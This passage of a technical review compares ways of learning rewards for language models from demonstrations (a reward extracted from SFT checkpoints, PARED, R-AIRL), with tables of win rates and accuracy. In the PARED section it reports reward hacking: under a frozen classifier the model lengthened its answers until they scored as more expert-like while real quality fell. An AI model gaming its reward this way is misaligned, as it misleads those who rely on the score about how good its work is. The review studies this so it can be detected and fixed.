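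$$\hat{r}(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a \mid s).$$

This difference can be positive or negative, so a longer answer no longer loses reward automatically.

The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further on this reward with the same prompts. According to a GPT-4o judge, the resulting models beat their SFT versions in 55% to 67% of comparisons on three sets of instructions. Without the halfway model, the win rates fell to 40% to 51%.

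It may seem odd that a model can improve by training on a reward extracted from itself. Suppose RL penalises moves away from the fine-tuned model with strength $\lambda$. By the same formula that explained the wrong-drawer failures, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{half}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

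With $\lambda = 1$, if an answer became twice as likely in the second half of SFT, the reward doubles its weight again. The reward therefore pushes the model further in the direction the demonstrations were already moving it. It adds no information about what the expert wanted, and would amplify any unwanted behavior the model learned in that half.

### A reward made of eight named features

A separate reward is easier to inspect if it depends on a few features with clear meanings. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, which describes each answer with eight numbers. These cover its length, its mix of topics, and its helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by another language model. A logistic classifier learns to separate expert answers from the policy's using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all.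 The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer came from the expert. As in GAIL, training alternates between the classifier and the policy.

Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiments, half for adults and half for children. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare its answers with those of the original model. In the table, "direct reward" means RL on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, without a classifier.

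| Training | Win rate with 500 demonstrations | Win rate with 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| PARED without SFT | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| PARED after SFT | 65.5% | 85.8% |
| Direct reward without SFT | – | 72.4% |
| Direct reward after SFT | – | 73.8% |
| DPO after SFT | – | 82.0% |

PARED added about seven points to SFT with either amount of data. With 500 demonstrations, PARED alone also did better than SFT alone, which suggests that a reward with few terms makes better use of limited data. But without SFT, PARED did no better than the direct reward, which uses only the demonstrations' prompts, so the scoring model's prior could account for all of PARED's gain in that setting. The demonstrations' effect on the reward showed up only after SFT, where learning the feature weights beat maximising the two scores by 12 points.

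That advantage didn't carry over to Gemma 3 4B. PARED after SFT won 61.8% of comparisons, and the direct reward after SFT won 75.9%.

The named features helped the researchers find a case of reward hacking. In one test, they trained the classifier once and then left it fixed while they trained the model. The classifier had given positive weights to length, and the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. By the end, the classifier usually rated the model's answers as more expert-like than the expert's, but the model's win rate had fallen from 79.0% to 58.1%. Updating the classifier during training kept the answers near 650 tokens.

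Removing length from the features also solved the problem, and it raised the score of PARED without SFT from 72.1% to 84.6%, above that of SFT alone. The choice of features, which a person had to make, therefore mattered more than which of the two training methods was used.

### Rewards for reasoning

Demonstrations of reasoning show how an expert reached an answer. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to these demonstrations. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a classifier to identify good reasoning and turns the classifier's output into a reward as AIRL does.

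A classifier that only separates expert text from model text can succeed by recognising the writing style. R-AIRL therefore also counts the model's own reasoning as good if it reaches the same final answer as the expert. The bad examples are reasoning that reaches a different answer, and copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate mistakes. In a test on school maths problems, counting matching answers as good raised a small model's accuracy from 31% to 56%.

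The next table compares SFT with the version of R-AIRL that gives one score per answer. "Outcome reward" means RL with a reward for a correct final answer. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MMLU-Pro contains difficult questions from many subjects, and MedReason contains medical exam questions.

| Test and model | SFT | R-AIRL | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
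| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 57.1% |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| MedReason, Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of the nine cases, and SFT did better with Llama on MMLU-Pro and MedReason. The large gains were all on GSM8K, the only test with demonstrations written by people. On the other two tests, R-AIRL's gains were within the margin of error. The comparison leaves out the models' scores before training, so it doesn't show whether SFT on the GSM8K demonstrations made the models worse.

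The outcome reward outperformed the learned reward in every comparison. Fanconi and colleagues present R-AIRL as a method for cases where nobody can check answers, but it compares each answer with the expert's. If the expert is usually right, that comparison alone could serve as an outcome reward, without a classifier. The learned reward would be more useful for questions without a single correct answer, which these experiments didn't include.

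Finer feedback made training less stable. When the classifier scored every token, Qwen2.5-7B got only 38.4% on GSM8K. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that rewards for each token worked better than one reward at the end. One difference is that their reward comes from two frozen models, while R-AIRL's classifier keeps changing and its mistakes can affect the policy at every token.

### When a learned reward adds something

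The best reason to learn a reward from text is that it lets a model learn from its own mistakes. In the emails and blogs test, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the model wrote all its drafts at the start instead of writing new ones as it improved. SFT doesn't use such drafts, and examples in a prompt can't correct faults that appear only in the model's own writing.

A reward can also be used to select among finished answers. Using R-AIRL's reward to choose the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy in 26 of 27 cases, usually by a few points. PARED's reward was less effective, and the answers chosen with it beat random ones in 58% of comparisons. R-AIRL can also help find errors. When the researchers changed one number or operator in a correct solution, the Llama version located the change to within seven tokens 80.6% of the time, compared with 33.1% by chance. However, it had been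 trained on the same kinds of artificial error.

A learned reward adds much less when someone can check the answer directly, or when an existing model already scores the quality that matters. For a handful of texts by one person, the evidence for training comes mainly from DITTO, whose experiments covered 20 authors, 16 paid participants and one small model from 2023. A fairer test for today's models would train one policy on DITTO's comparisons and another on the judgments of a strong model with the same few texts in its prompt.
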